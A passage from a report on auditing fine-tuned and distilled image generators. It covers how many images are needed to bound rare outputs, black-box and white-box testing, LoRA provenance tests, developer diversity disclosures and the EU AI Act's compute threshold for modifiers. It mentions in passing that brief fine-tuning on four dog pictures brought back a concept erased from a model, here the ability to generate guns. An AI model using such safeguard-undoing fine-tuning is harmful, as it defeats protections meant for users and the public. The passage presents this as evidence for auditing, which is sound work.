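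Rare outcomes need even more images. If a model makes no nude images in n attempts, its true rate could be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 93 clean images, the rate could be as high as 3%. It takes about 3,000 clean images to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

As the last column of the table shows, an auditor needs only about a quarter as many new images in total if the parent's developer has already measured the parent's share of red cars on a very large sample. This requires the auditor to use the same prompts, guidance, sampler, image size and colour-labelling method as the developer.

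A parent's test results are a useful baseline for the derivative, but they can't replace testing the derivative itself. In the gun experiment, for example, an accurate report on the ESD-edited model would have become inaccurate after the model was briefly trained on four pictures of a dog.

### Testing with and without the weights

An auditor with black-box access can send prompts and collect images but can't see the weights. This is enough for all the counts above, and CSF can also identify the likely base model this way. Black-box testing covers the whole service as customers use it, including any filters or automatic changes to the prompt. But the auditor has to choose the prompts and may never try the ones whose outputs changed. If the service hides its guidance setting, the auditor can't tell whether a loss of variety comes from the weights or from that setting.

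White-box access, which includes the weights, helps an auditor decide where to look. The auditor can compare the two models part by part. If the text encoder and decoder are identical to the parent's, any change in behaviour must come from the denoising network or the sampling settings. With a copy of both models, the auditor can also run DriftScope's search for affected words, or generate images from both with the same seeds and settings to see which prompts give different pictures.

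A statistical test can also show whether someone has altered a model. *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes one test that links LoRA versions to their base, Stable Diffusion 1.5, and another that flags them as modified. The first recognised the base of every LoRA version at strengths of 0.3 and 0.7 but sometimes failed at 1.0 and 1.5. It missed LoRAs there that were trained on chest X-rays and satellite images, which look very different from the base model's usual output. The second test flagged most LoRA versions as modified. An auditor can use such results to check a seller's claim that a model is unaltered, but not to find which prompts the alteration affects.

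An auditor still needs to count images, because a difference in the weights or the attention maps is only a reason to test a prompt.

### What developers disclose

Developers are in the best position to compare a derivative with its parent, since they have both models and know how they trained them. Some report a loss of variety openly. Hugging Face's *Z Image Turbo* page reproduces a table in which the makers of Z-Image, a recent open image generator, rate their own versions:

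| Version | Training | Steps | Guidance | Visual quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Omni-Base | Pre-training | 50 | Yes | Medium | High |
| Z-Image | Pre-training and supervised fine-tuning | 50 | Yes | High | Medium |
| Z-Image-Turbo | Pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 8 | No | Very high | Low |

The ratings are consistent with the independent test described earlier, in which Turbo left far more prompts unsolved than Z-Image did. They also show that images became better-looking but less varied at each stage.

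The table's ratings show that Turbo's images are less varied than Z-Image's, but not why. Turbo differs from Z-Image in its distillation, its reinforcement learning and its lack of guidance, and each of these can change variety. The table has no numbers for quality or diversity, and no column for defaults such as colours or the gender of the people shown. Its labels are also loose. It rates Z-Image "Medium" for diversity, while the description on Hugging Face's *Z Image Turbo FP8* page says the same model has "high diversity across identities, poses, compositions, and layouts". A user would still have to test which kinds of image have become rarer in Turbo's output.

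Most people who share LoRAs provide much less. Of the 63,288 that Africa and colleagues collected, only 21% came with a detailed training record, including the learning rate and information about the images. Another 45% came with a record of only the base model, the length of training and one trigger word. Uploaders can also edit these records. Predictors that use the weights could fill some of the gaps, for example by identifying the kind of subject or flagging an unusually strong update.

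### When a modifier takes on legal duties

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to document them, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. A text-to-image model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). In July 2025, the European Commission (2025) issued guidelines explaining how it interprets these rules, including when they apply to people who modify someone else's model.

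According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Even then, their duties cover only the modification, which means documenting the changes and the new training data. If they don't know and can't estimate how much computation the original took, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for models that the Act classes as a systemic risk, according to the law firm Freshfields.

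The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. But the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. According to the FAQ, full enforcement, including fines, starts on 2 August 2026, with an extra year for models on the market before August 2025.

Training a typical LoRA takes far less compute than the limit. *Z-Image* (2025) reports that training the model took 314,000 hours on H800 graphics cards in total. A third of that is about 105,000 hours, or 12 years on a single card. Ruiz and colleagues' DreamBooth training took around five minutes, less than a millionth of that time. The fallback limit is lower, but a typical LoRA is still far below it. A card that sustains about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 23,000 hours to perform a third of 10²³ operations.

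Step distillation uses more computing power than a LoRA but should usually stay below the limit too. To reach the limit of 105,000 card-hours, a developer would have to run 64 cards for 68 days. The experiment that distilled FLUX.1-dev with three different losses reported results after 4,500 training iterations. Each iteration would have to take about 22 minutes on 64 cards for such a run to reach the limit, and iterations normally take seconds. A developer who retrained a model on a very large new collection of images could exceed the limit, especially if the original took little computing power to train.

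The threshold applies only to developers other than the original one. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that, under the guidelines, a model that its original developer changes after the main training run, including by fine-tuning, still counts as the same model. On that reading, Z-Image-Turbo isn't legally a new model, although its developer rates its diversity as low and its parent's as medium. The developer still has a provider's duties, but these may not require it to give users much information. Providers of models under a genuinely free and open licence don't have to give technical documentation to the authorities or to companies that build on the model, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

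The one-third rule is meant to identify modifications that significantly change a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Computing power is a rough guide to such changes, and a much worse guide to the changes that matter to most users of image generators. The training on four pictures of a dog that restored a model's ability to generate guns used far too little computing power to make anyone a provider, so whoever published the result would have had no duty under these rules to document the change.
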